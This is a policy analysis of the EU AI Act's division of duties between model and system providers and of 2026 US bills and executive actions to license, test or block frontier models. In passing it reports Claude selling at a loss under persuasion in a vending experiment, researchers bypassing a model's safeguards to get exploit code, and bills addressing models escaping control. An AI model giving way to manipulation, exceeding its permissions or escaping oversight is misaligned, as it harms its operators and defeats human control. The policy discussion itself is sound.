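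| Human oversight | Information that helps to interpret the model's outputs | That a recruiter can understand, question and override a ranking |

When the firm sells the program to an employer, the employer is the program's deployer and receives the firm's instructions for use. The employer has no right to the Annex XII documents, which go only to companies that integrate the model. If the firm misunderstands one of the model's limitations or leaves it out of the instructions, the employer may never learn of it.

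*Replacing the model.* After a year, the model provider retires the version that the firm uses. The firm has to repeat its fine-tuning and testing on the new version, and it will probably need a new conformity assessment. The Act does not entitle the firm to keep the old version, so the firm would be wise to negotiate a long notice period in the written agreement.

An employer notices that the program gives low ranks to nearly all applicants over fifty. The firm must correct the program, and the national authority can investigate the firm. The cause might lie in the firm's fine-tuning data or in the original model, which the national authority does not supervise. If the authority cannot get the information it needs about the model, Article 75(3) lets it ask the AI Office, which must supply any information the Office considers relevant within 30 days. This seems to be the Act's most direct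 link between the two supervisors.

### Whether compliance carries over from model to system

Under the AI Act, a model's compliance with Chapter V creates no presumption that a system built on it meets any of the high-risk requirements. The recruitment firm can include the model provider's evidence in its own file, but a national authority may question that evidence.

The legislators did write a rule of this kind for cybersecurity. Under the new Article 42(3), a high-risk system that meets the conditions of the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's general law on the security of digital products, also counts as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements. They wrote no similar rule for models, and even at model level the code of practice creates no presumption of conformity. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes the code as creating one, but recital 41 in *The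 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI* rules this out.

A presumption would save the recruitment firm little work anyway, because the model provider's duties and the firm's cover different risks. The provider of a model with systemic risk tests whether it could help someone make a biological weapon or attack a power grid. The firm needs to know whether its program ranks nurses and lorry drivers fairly, and good results on the provider's tests are no evidence of that. Fine-tuning also changes the model, so even a bias test by the original developer would not establish how the firm's version behaves.

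But the lack of reliance wastes some effort. If 500 companies build recruitment tools on the same model, each may have to discover the same basic weaknesses for itself. The model provider could test for them once and share the results, and a written agreement could require this. The companies would still have to test their own products, but they would know which weaknesses to check for.

### Who supervises systems after the Digital Omnibus

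The AI Office supervises general-purpose models, and national authorities supervise most AI systems. Since 2 August 2026, the amended Article 75 has also given the AI Office sole responsibility for two groups of systems. The first is systems built on a general-purpose model by the model's provider or another company in the same corporate group. The second is systems that are, or form part of, very large online platforms or search engines, which have special duties under EU law.

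Some systems in the first group stay with national authorities:

- systems related to the regulated products in Annex I, such as medical devices
- systems for critical infrastructure
- systems that police and border authorities provide, and some that financial institutions provide
- systems for the administration of justice

A national authority supervises the recruitment firm's ranking tool because the tool uses another company's model. If the model's developer sold its own ranking tool, the AI Office would supervise that tool. If the developer bought the recruitment firm, the AI Office would probably take over supervision of the firm's tool, even if the tool did not change. National authorities would still supervise the employers that use it, because the AI Office supervises deployers only if they are also the provider or belong to the provider's group.

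The AI Office receives reports of serious incidents involving the systems it supervises and passes the relevant information to national authorities. It can inspect business premises in the EU, make a company's commitments binding and impose fines. To enforce some of its decisions, it can add daily penalties of up to 5% of a company's average daily income or turnover. A national authority that suspects a breach can ask the AI Office to act, and the office must reply within four months.

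The main argument for this arrangement is that one supervisor can examine the whole product. When a chatbot gives dangerous advice, the fault may lie in the model's training, the system prompt or a filter. If one company controls all three, it makes little sense to have one authority investigate the model and another investigate the rest. Recital 31 of the Omnibus gives coherence and the reach of these systems as reasons. Experience with EU privacy law also supports central enforcement. Teichmann, citing the legal scholar Philipp Hacker, notes that the Irish data-protection authority in effect set the pace of enforcement for all of Europe.

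Twenty-one member states commented on an earlier draft in February 2026, and several had doubts, according to the Council of the EU's *MS comments on the second Presidency compromise text* (2026). Austria stated its "strong opposition" to overriding national supervision. It gave the example of software that identifies students and monitors them for cheating in exams, which could fall under several categories with different supervisors. The Czech government found "undertaking", the Act's term for a corporate group, unclear. Sweden supported some of the changes but wanted national authorities to be able to refuse requests for help that would disrupt their own work.

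Where the law requires an outside body to assess one of these systems before release, the Commission is responsible for the assessment. Spain also objected to this, warning that the Commission would lose independence if it both approved a system and later policed it. The draft allowed the Commission to have notified bodies carry out the assessment ("may"), and the final law requires it to do so ("shall"). This partly answers the objection, although the notified body still acts on the Commission's behalf.

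The Netherlands suggested that national authorities should keep their powers over systems for public benefits, law enforcement, migration and justice. The final exceptions are narrower. They cover the administration of justice, but for policing and border control they cover only systems that the authorities themselves provide.

Staffing may be the most serious problem. The AI Office had about 125 employees in late 2025, according to Gardhouse and colleagues, and only some of them worked on regulation. It paid senior technical staff the equivalent of $52,000 to $109,000 a year, while the UK AI Security Institute paid $126,000 to $175,000. The Omnibus provides for adequate resources but leaves the amount to the normal EU budget process. The office already has to choose which models to examine, and it now also supervises many of the world's most widely used AI products.

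On balance, merging supervision under the AI Office is sensible when one company makes both the model and the system, as long as the office gets the staff. But this divides supervision by ownership, so two recruitment tools that work the same way and carry the same risks could fall under different authorities that interpret the rules differently. The two sets of duties also remain separate under a shared supervisor, just as the FAA approves both aircraft designs and airlines but decides on each separately.

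### Whether the duties fall on the right companies

Teichmann defends the Act's overall division of duties with four principles. A duty should fall on whoever controls the relevant part of the product, can foresee the harm, benefits from the product and can prevent the harm. The developer of a large model chooses its training data and can test it thoroughly, so it should deal with general risks. A hospital or employer knows its patients or applicants, so it should deal with the risks of its own use.

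These principles explain much of the Act, but they can conflict. A developer that publishes its model's weights gives up control over later uses, which Teichmann sees as a reason to relax the developer's duties. But the developer chose to give up that control, and it may still be the company most capable of testing the model. The Act gives priority to control for ordinary open-source models and to the developer's capability for those with systemic risk. The four principles alone do not determine which should prevail.

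The recruitment firm must show that its program is accurate and robust, but it cannot inspect the model's weights and may not see the developer's test results. Its ability to prove accuracy and robustness depends largely on what its supplier agrees to share. The firm's position seems to contradict Teichmann's further conclusion that no company has to do more than it can.

### Agents whose risks arise between the two levels

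Gardhouse and colleagues argue that this problem is worse for AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision. An agent's behaviour depends on its tools, permissions and setting as well as its model. A model provider cannot foresee every combination, and the company that assembles the agent may not know enough about the model.

In one experiment, Anthropic had its model Claude run a small vending machine in its office. The agent sold metal cubes below cost and gave large discounts to employees who asked for them. A later version at the *Wall Street Journal*'s headquarters lost more than $1,000 and gave away a PlayStation 5. These losses happened only because the model was too easy to persuade and the system also let it set prices and grant discounts.

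The losses were trivial, but the same thing could happen with a high-risk system. Suppose the recruitment firm turns its program into an agent that searches the web for information about applicants, ranks them and sends rejections. A search tool from a third company confuses an applicant with a convicted fraudster of the same name, the model does not correct the error, and the agent rejects the applicant. Providers have to report a serious incident only if they can establish a causal link to their own model or system, and each company might reasonably conclude that the main cause lay elsewhere.

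The company that made the search tool is neither a model provider nor a system provider, so the Act reaches it mainly through the written agreement in Article 25(4). Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that contracts can be relied on so heavily. The new fines make the agreement harder to ignore, but the rule still covers only tools in high-risk systems and exempts most open-source ones. An agent that books travel or manages a company's email is usually not high-risk, so its provider owes none of the high-risk duties and the maker of its tools doesn't need an agreement.

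The code of practice covers part of the gap at model level. Providers that follow it must test models with systemic risk as parts of larger systems, including with tools, and must consider risks such as collusion between AI systems. Such tests may show that a model is easy to persuade or tends to exceed its instructions. But the provider chooses the tools for these tests, and a customer may connect the model to very different ones.

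Gardhouse and colleagues think that companies further down the chain need technical means to monitor agents and override their actions, in addition to documents. They also want the AI Office or another central body to pool the information that companies already report under the Act, because no single company can see how agents from different developers affect one another. The Omnibus takes a small step towards this by sending the AI Office incident reports about the high-risk systems that the Office supervises. But reports about agents built on another company's model will mostly go to national authorities, even though knowledge is most divided between companies in those cases.

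## US bills that would license or block frontier models

The EU lets developers release general-purpose models without prior approval. Several members of the US Congress want more government control over frontier models, the most capable ones, which US bills usually identify by the amount of computation used in training. Some proposals would keep a model off the market until the government licensed it. Others would let developers release models without a licence but allow the government to block dangerous ones.

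Congress has not enacted any of the bills that would license or block frontier models. Eleven AI bills cleared committee in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Any bill still pending when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

### Proposals from 2023 to 2025

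In September 2023 Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, published a short framework for an AI law. They wanted an independent body to license companies that develop advanced general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk uses, such as facial recognition. To keep its licence, a company would have had to test its models before deployment, manage their risks and report harmful incidents. The framework did not settle whether each new model would need its own approval. It would also have required companies that used AI for important decisions to tell the people affected and offer them a human review.

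Licensing had some support in the industry then. OpenAI openly advocated it for powerful models, as CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* recalls.

In December 2024 Senator Mitt Romney introduced S. 5616, which would have created an AI Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department. The office would have reviewed frontier models before release for biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber risks, and it could have blocked a release if the developer's safeguards were inadequate. The bill addressed these extreme risks and did not regulate everyday use of the models by hospitals or employers. It lapsed within weeks, when that Congress ended.

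Hawley and Blumenthal introduced another proposal, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, in September 2025. It would require developers above a computing threshold to submit their models to the Department of Energy for testing before putting them on the market, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. The department would have 90 days to set up the programme, and developers that did not comply would face fines of at least $1 million a day, according to LegisLetter's *S. 2938*.

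The U.S. Congress' *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) would make testing compulsory but does not set a standard that a model must pass. Its stated purpose is to give Congress evidence for later regulation. Within 360 days, the department would have to recommend a permanent system of oversight, which could include certification and licensing. MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act*, a supportive analysis, points out that the options even include nationalisation. The bill would therefore postpone the decision on whether to license models until the government had tested some.

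### What the FRONTIER Act would require of developers

Representatives Jay Obernolte (R-California) and Lori Trahan (D-Massachusetts) released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act on 4 June 2026. It would have required large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes the draft's federal testing programme as voluntary, so developers would not have needed approval to release a model. According to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), the draft would also have given a statutory basis to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing centre.

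Seven weeks later, Obernolte, Trahan and four other members introduced the part on frontier models as a separate bill, as *Congress moves at tech pace* describes. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations. Its duties increase with the developer's size, measured over the previous three years.

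| Developer | Revenue and AI spending | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Any frontier developer | No minimum | Publish a report on each new frontier model by the time of release; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Also register, publish and follow a safety framework, and undergo a yearly audit |
| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Also hire an independent verification organisation |

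Under the registration rule, a large developer "may not develop, deploy, or operate a frontier model" without a current statement on file and a paid fee. The statement only identifies the company, its offices, its main owners and its contacts. Although the rule resembles a licence, the bill gives officials no power to refuse a statement on the ground that a model is unsafe. The penalty for operating without a statement is $10,000 a day, which is trivial for a company that has spent $1 billion on AI.

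The safety framework resembles the one in the EU's code of practice, and the company would again set its own risk thresholds. A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would set minimum requirements for these frameworks. The auditor would check each year whether the company had followed its framework.

The bill defines a model's boundary more loosely than Sun and colleagues do. It counts a new feature, a new option for customers to fine-tune the model, or the release of its weights as a "substantial modification" if the change calls for a new assessment of catastrophic risk. The developer would then have to publish a new report even if it had not changed the model's parameters. Giving a chatbot control of a web browser, for example, might qualify. This definition would cover some dangerous changes that one based on parameters would miss, but the Under Secretary would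 have to write criteria for which features matter.

### Private verifiers licensed by the government

The largest developers would also have to hire an independent verification organisation, a private evaluator licensed by the Under Secretary, and give it access to staff, systems and unredacted records. The verifier would report at least every six months on whether the developer's precautions were adequate, including for models used only inside the company.

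Under the FRONTIER Act, precautions are adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The bill defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk of contributing, in a single incident, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve help with weapons, certain harmful acts without meaningful human oversight, or a model escaping control. Two honest verifiers could easily disagree about whether precautions are adequate, because a new model's benefits and the probability of a catastrophe are both hard to estimate.

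A verifier could not stop a release. It would send its report to the company and the Under Secretary at the same time, and the company would have 14 days to explain what it would do about any weaknesses. The verifier would then have seven days to give an opinion on whether the response was adequate. If it concluded that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter to the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours.

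Andrew Freedman, who runs the verification advocacy group Fathom, supports the arrangement because fixed rules cannot keep up with the technology. In a statement reproduced by Capitol Releases, he argues for competing verifiers that are "accountable for real-world outcomes". The July bill makes them only partly accountable. The Under Secretary could revoke a verifier's licence if models it had verified turned out to be inadequately safe, unless the verifier had identified the problem and the developer had ignored its advice. But people harmed in a catastrophe generally could not sue the verifier unless they showed, by clear and convincing evidence, wilful misconduct that caused death or serious injury. Some immunity may be necessary to attract verifiers, since a single claim could bankrupt one.

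The market for verifiers would also be very small. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) counts roughly five frontier developers and suggests that at this scale the government might test models faster and more independently. The paper comments on a different policy blueprint, but one that also relies on private assessors. A verifier with one or two customers would have a strong reason to keep them. The FRONTIER Act requires verifiers to be independent of the AI industry and to disclose their funding, but a developer would still choose its own. Allowing the Under Secretary to assign verifiers would address this more directly.

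### The power to stop a model

The July text lets the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a frontier model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. An order could cover development and internal use as well as release, and could be limited to certain users, purposes or means of access. The Secretary might, for example, leave a chatbot on sale but stop the developer from offering the same model as an agent that can run code on customers' computers.

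The Secretary would first issue a provisional order based on a preliminary determination, normally after giving the company notice and a chance to fix the problem. The company could apply for a hearing within ten days, and the Secretary would have to decide within 30 days of the application. The decision could therefore come as late as day 40, leaving the Secretary only five days to issue a final order before the provisional one lapsed on day 45. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only with a new finding based on current facts.

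Violating an order could cost up to $10 million a day, and a person who did so wilfully could face ten years in prison. An order would also normally cover modified versions of the model and later models trained substantially on its outputs. Otherwise, a company could get around the order by training a slightly different model on the blocked one's outputs and releasing that instead.

These penalties are heavy, but the Secretary could use the power only after finding a present or impending catastrophic risk, and would have the burden of showing adequate evidence at the hearing. A model with serious but less urgent problems could stay on sale, whereas a licensing authority could refuse to approve it.

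Other proposals would also give the government power to stop models. A bipartisan bill from July 2026 would require developers to have a "kill switch" and let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown in certain emergencies (Roll Call, *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill*, 2026). In September, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that combined a power to block unsafe models with a duty of care for AI companies (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026).

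Anthropic circulated a narrower alternative, which Politico published on 16 October. The Next Web reported that month that, under the draft, the government could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and evaluators would need no licence. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, called the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it might make stopping a dangerous release harder than it already was. Requiring the government to go to court first would protect developers from arbitrary decisions by officials, but it would also give a developer more time to release a dangerous model.

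### Federal law for development, state law for deployment

Under the US Constitution, Congress can override state laws on a subject, which lawyers call pre-emption. Obernolte and Trahan wanted to use this power so that, roughly, the federal government would regulate how companies develop models and the states would keep regulating how people and businesses use them.

The Great American AI Act would have stopped states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", as quoted in Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. The two sponsors argued for a single national framework in Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Without one, a company could face different safety rules in every state for a model it trains only once.

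In *Congress Should Do Something*, the legal researcher Charlie Bullock (2026) called the draft the best federal framework so far for frontier AI safety, but judged it harmful overall because it would displace so many state laws for the sake of uniformity. A state law on how developers test for discrimination, for example, might "target" model development and therefore be displaced. The draft's own safety rules concerned catastrophes, so they would not replace that protection.

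The July FRONTIER Act narrowed the override of state law to public disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting, and only where they concern catastrophic risk. States could still regulate businesses that use AI, protect children, set rules for their own agencies' use of AI and enforce general laws, such as those on fraud. The sponsors' *Section-by-Section Summary*, from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, lists California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as examples of the laws they wanted to override. Unlike the June draft, the July text set no end date.

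The narrower wording would probably have saved the hypothetical law on discrimination, because biased hiring is not a catastrophic risk under the bill. But the July bill would have stopped states from requiring outside approval for catastrophic risks before a model's release, and it would not have created a federal licence for those risks.

The division between development and deployment also becomes unclear when a company does both. Section 9 of the FRONTIER Act counts anyone who trains or owns a model as a developer. A recruitment firm that fine-tunes another company's model and sells it as hiring software would probably qualify. A state could still regulate how employers use the software. But if the state required the firm to train the model differently, the firm might argue that this regulated development, and a court would have to decide whether the rule fell within one of the three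 subjects.

By December the main sponsors of new bills no longer sought to override stronger state laws. Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would not do so, and neither would the two newer bills, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), an article in the newsletter Transformer. Obernolte is not a formal sponsor of the revised bill, although Trahan says they are still talking. The September Senate draft and Anthropic's draft would both have overridden at least some state laws, so the idea may return in negotiations.

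Without pre-emption, federal and state rules would overlap, and a model developer might have to satisfy two safety regulators. But a state could tighten its rules if the federal regulator were slow or too lenient.

### Approval and testing in the December bills

The revised FRONTIER Act keeps private verifiers and gives the government power to block dangerous models, but it sets no binding federal safety standards, according to Hashim and colleagues. It remains the least prescriptive of the three main bills now before Congress. The other two would give the government more control over releases.

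Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, announced the MONITOR Act in a news release on 3 December (Targeted News Service). It would create a full licensing system, under which developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues say the bill would in effect put into law what the Trump administration already does. Like the FRONTIER Act, it relies on independent verification organisations for testing. Schiff had already called for compulsory independent monitors inside AI companies in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026).

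Licensing makes the regulator's capacity much more important. If the Commerce Department had too few experts, it could either approve models without examining them properly or delay safe ones. The Institute for Security and Technology makes a similar point about the blueprint it reviewed, where the strength of the requirement would depend on CAISI's staff and tools. Private verifiers would do some of the work, but officials would still need enough expertise to notice a poor assessment.

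The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies released them or used them internally. The government would set safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, published an outline of the bill on 19 November and a discussion draft about two weeks later.

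The draft would require a company that trained a powerful model only to help design its successor to let the evaluators test it before using it internally. EU law leaves this situation uncertain. The draft would also let CAISI limit how fast a company's models improve, or restrict the computing power and other resources that go into developing them. CAISI could also require a set level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect allow it to ban fully automated AI research.

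Hashim and colleagues call the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three bills. It clearly is in scope, but the MONITOR Act seems stricter on prior approval. Under the MONITOR Act's licence, a model stays off the market until officials approve it. The SAFE draft, as they describe it, gives the Secretary the power to block a model, so one that had been tested and met the standards could presumably go ahead unless the Secretary intervened.

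Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after enactment. If Congress passed it in mid-2027, developers would not have to meet most of its requirements until the end of 2028, and they would probably have released several more generations of models by then. The Secretary's emergency powers would take effect almost immediately, so the Secretary could act in some cases before the other requirements applied.

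The sponsors also want the bill to be "a floor – not a ceiling", so that states can go further (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). It is the only one of the three with a formal Republican sponsor, Maloy.

### Whether 10^26 operations finds the right models

On 4 December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had taken fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Under the July FRONTIER Act, models below that threshold would not be frontier models, however capable they were.

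Anthropic would probably still be covered, because a company becomes a frontier developer by training, or starting to train, a single model above the threshold. But it would have to submit a report before release only for models above that threshold. The Commerce Secretary's emergency power also applies only to frontier models. A developer could therefore have a safety framework, a yearly audit and a licensed verifier while its newest and most capable model fell outside the rules governing release.

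The bill may cover some of these models because it adds the computation used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to that used for the original training. If a developer used 7 × 10^25 operations to train a model and then 4 × 10^25 to improve it, the total of 1.1 × 10^26 would cross the threshold. Kaplan's figures may not use the same method. However, the bill does not clearly count the computation a larger model uses to write training data for a smaller one, although that data can be an important source of the smaller model's capabilities.

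The problem is likely to grow, since Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms. If developers halve the computation needed for a given capability each year, a model that takes 2 × 10^26 operations in 2026 could have an equally capable successor in 2029 that takes 2.5 × 10^25, a quarter of the threshold.

The July text would let the Under Secretary raise the threshold but not lower it. The sponsors apparently assumed that developers would keep using more computation, so the threshold would soon cover too many models. If efficiency improves faster than computing budgets grow, the threshold would cover too few models, and only Congress could lower it.

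A compute threshold is still useful because it can be applied before training starts, whereas testing for dangerous capabilities requires a working model and agreement about what to measure. The bill could keep 10^26 operations as an automatic trigger and let the regulator designate smaller models, as the EU does below its own threshold of 10^25. It could instead use the spending limits it already contains to cover every leading model from a very large developer, regardless of compute. This choice matters even more for a licensing law, because a model below the threshold would need no approval.

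### Objections to licensing models

Developers of open-weight models have the most obvious reason to oppose a licence. A company that publishes a model's weights cannot promise the government that a particular filter will stay in place. A licence that required such a promise would in practice ban open release. That would hurt researchers who need to inspect models and companies that want to run them on their own computers. Americans could still download models from abroad, so the ban might mainly harm domestic developers.

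But the same loss of control makes approval before release more valuable. An emergency order under the FRONTIER Act would bind the developer, its affiliates and people who knowingly acted with them, but it could not retrieve copies that thousands of other people had already downloaded. A regulator could reasonably allow the open release of models that posed little danger even without safeguards and require controlled access for the rest. Foreign models would still limit what any US licence could achieve.

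Some critics worry that licensing would protect the companies that already lead the market. This suspicion is understandable, given OpenAI's early support for licensing. A large company can afford lawyers and months of testing, while a new competitor may run out of money waiting for approval.

The FRONTIER Act's sponsors respond by tying the heavier duties to spending. According to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, this lets smaller innovators build technology instead of dealing with unnecessary red tape. The reply is convincing for most start-ups, which will never spend $1 billion on AI development, but less so for the few that might challenge the leaders, since they would reach the thresholds while still trying to catch up. A licensing law could help these challengers by setting short deadlines for decisions and charging fees that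 rise with a company's revenue.

The hardest objection to answer is that politicians could misuse control over releases. The president can fire the Commerce Secretary, so a president who disliked a company, or the political views its chatbot expressed, could have the Secretary delay its application without refusing it. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, listed free expression as a question for further study in the Great American AI Act, even though that bill would not have required approval.

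The July FRONTIER Act contains several protections against this. Orders would need written reasons and would expire, Congress would receive copies, and a company could challenge a final order in court. The bill would also make its procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. However, except for constitutional claims, courts could not normally review a provisional order until the Secretary issued a final one. An official could therefore keep a model off the market for up to 45 days on weak evidence, which is a long time when competitors release new models every few months.

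Supporters of a statute can answer that officials already influence releases, and that a licensing law would at least give companies published criteria, deadlines and a right of appeal. It could also give the decision to a commission whose members serve fixed terms, as at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. On balance, the risk of political misuse is a strong argument against giving one Secretary an open-ended power to approve models, but a much weaker one against licensing in general.

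### Which proposals also cover later use

The table compares who would control a model's release with what each proposal would require of the people and businesses that use it afterwards.

| Proposal | Who decides about the model | Approval before release? | Rules for later use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blumenthal-Hawley framework, 2023 | Independent oversight body | Licence for the developer | Notice and human review for important decisions |
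| S. 5616, 2024 | AI Safety Review Office | Review, with power to stop a release | No general rules |
| AI Risk Evaluation Act, 2025 | Department of Energy tests; no pass mark | Compulsory testing only | None yet; a later plan could propose some |
| Great American AI Act, June 2026 | Developer | No | Mostly left to the states |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Developer, unless the Commerce Secretary intervenes | No | Left to the states, apart from limits in an emergency order |
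| FRONTIER Act, revised | Developer, unless the government intervenes | No | Stronger state laws remain |
| MONITOR Act | Government, using private verifiers | Yes | Stronger state laws remain |
| SAFE AI Act draft | Commerce Secretary, using government evaluators | Compulsory testing, with power to block | Developer liability; stronger state laws remain |

Only the 2023 framework clearly combined a licence for developers with general rules for organisations that use AI. Under it, a hospital or bank would still not have needed a licence to use a model. The MONITOR Act has the clearest requirement for model approval, but Hashim and colleagues mention no duties in it for businesses that later build on or use the model.

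The SAFE AI Act would affect later use through liability. If an agent broke into another company's computers while carrying out an ordinary task, its developer could have to pay for the damage, even if a customer had chosen the task. This would give developers a reason to restrict dangerous uses in their contracts and to monitor what their agents do. But the rule would not require employers to have any particular training or competence, even if they used an agent carelessly.

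For most uses, these bills leave system-level duties to existing federal law and the states. Under the July FRONTIER Act, state attorneys general could opt in to receive developers' incident reports and verifiers' assessments, and the public could read a redacted version of each assessment. A state that learned of a weakness in a model could warn hospitals or employers that use it. But the reports would cover catastrophic risks, so they would rarely help a state decide whether a model was accurate enough for triage or fair enough for hiring.

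## US controls already in force on release and on use

Congress has not passed a law to license frontier models, but in June 2026 federal officials kept new models from two companies off the open market. They used export-control law against Anthropic and made an informal request to OpenAI. States have passed their own laws on frontier developers and require a permit for a few uses of AI.

### An executive order that disclaims licensing

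In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Mythos was exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws. President Trump responded on 2 June with Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). The order told agencies to develop a classified test of models' cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency uses the results to decide which models are "covered frontier models".

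The order also directed agencies to design a voluntary framework for these models. A developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The government helps choose the partners. The order does not provide for a decision when the 30 days end.

Section 3 of the order does not authorise "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This disclaimer covers only the powers in that section, and section 5 preserves every power that agencies have under other laws. The order also creates no rights that a company could enforce in court. A developer therefore could not use it to stop an agency from demanding a licence on another legal basis, as the Commerce Department did ten days after the order.

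### Export controls on two Anthropic models

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that both products use the same underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards and was open to the public. Mythos had fewer safeguards, and only a small group of partners could use it, to defend computer systems.

On 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either product, even one of its own employees in the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both products for everyone. The department's letter did not explain the security concern in detail, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026).

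The concern came from a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable's safeguards. They got it to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic replied that much weaker models could do the same, and that every model it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but if it is right, the order restricted Fable over something customers could already do with other products.

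The legal basis was also new. The Commerce Department relied on its power to control emerging technologies and on a rule about foreign military intelligence. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two departures from earlier practice:

- The department seems to have treated the model itself as controlled technology, when earlier rules had covered only weights or source code.
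- It treated remote access through an API as an export. Its own published opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 took the opposite view of cloud software, and a bill before Congress would give it the power it now claimed to have.

A customer of Anthropic with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order, partly on the ground that it exceeded the department's authority.

On 26 June the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos. On 30 June the Commerce Department lifted the controls on both products, and Fable went back on sale the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, to block the technique in Amazon's report. It blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, but it also blocks more harmless coding requests than before.

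Anthropic had also agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and cooperate with the government on protocols for future models. In his letter, Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the controls if Anthropic failed to meet these commitments or if circumstances changed (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*).

The order named two models, but officials were in effect judging each product together with its safeguards and its users. Fable and Mythos shared an underlying model, yet for four days the trusted partners could use Mythos while Fable stayed unavailable. Anthropic then satisfied the government by adding a filter, which is a second model in the same system under Sun and colleagues' definition.

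In the weeks before launch, Anthropic and others, including the US government, spent thousands of hours testing Fable's safeguards. The government still restricted the product three days after launch because of one outside report. Unlike this cooperation, an approval normally gives the holder some assurance about when the authority may reopen the question, even if the approval is not permanent.

### The delayed launch of GPT-5.6

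In late June two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to government-approved partners. This was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026).

OpenAI agreed and opened a limited preview on 26 June, stating publicly that it was doing so at the government's request. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), the company objected to making this kind of process the long-term default, saying it kept the best tools from the people who needed them, including those who defend computer networks. It called the preview the strongest path to a wider release within weeks.

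CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, then tested the model, while OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. On 7 July a source told Axios that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light", and OpenAI launched the model publicly two days later. A White House official rejected that description in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), saying "No such permission is required or granted". By the official's account, the tests and meetings were voluntary, and the companies alone decided when and how widely to release their models.

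### The August framework and the September Accord

The administration finished the voluntary framework in early August but did not publish it. Fortune (2026) reports that the administration presented its contents to a handful of companies, which agreed to take part.

Most of what outsiders know comes from people at or near those meetings. Axios's August *Scoop* (2026) cites them as saying that the framework covers closed models, but not open ones, with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, and that it doesn't clearly define either term. During the 30-day review, the model stays in a high-security environment, the developer limits its own employees' access, and detailed logs record who uses it. Officials from several parts of the administration take part in the review, so no single office is responsible for it.

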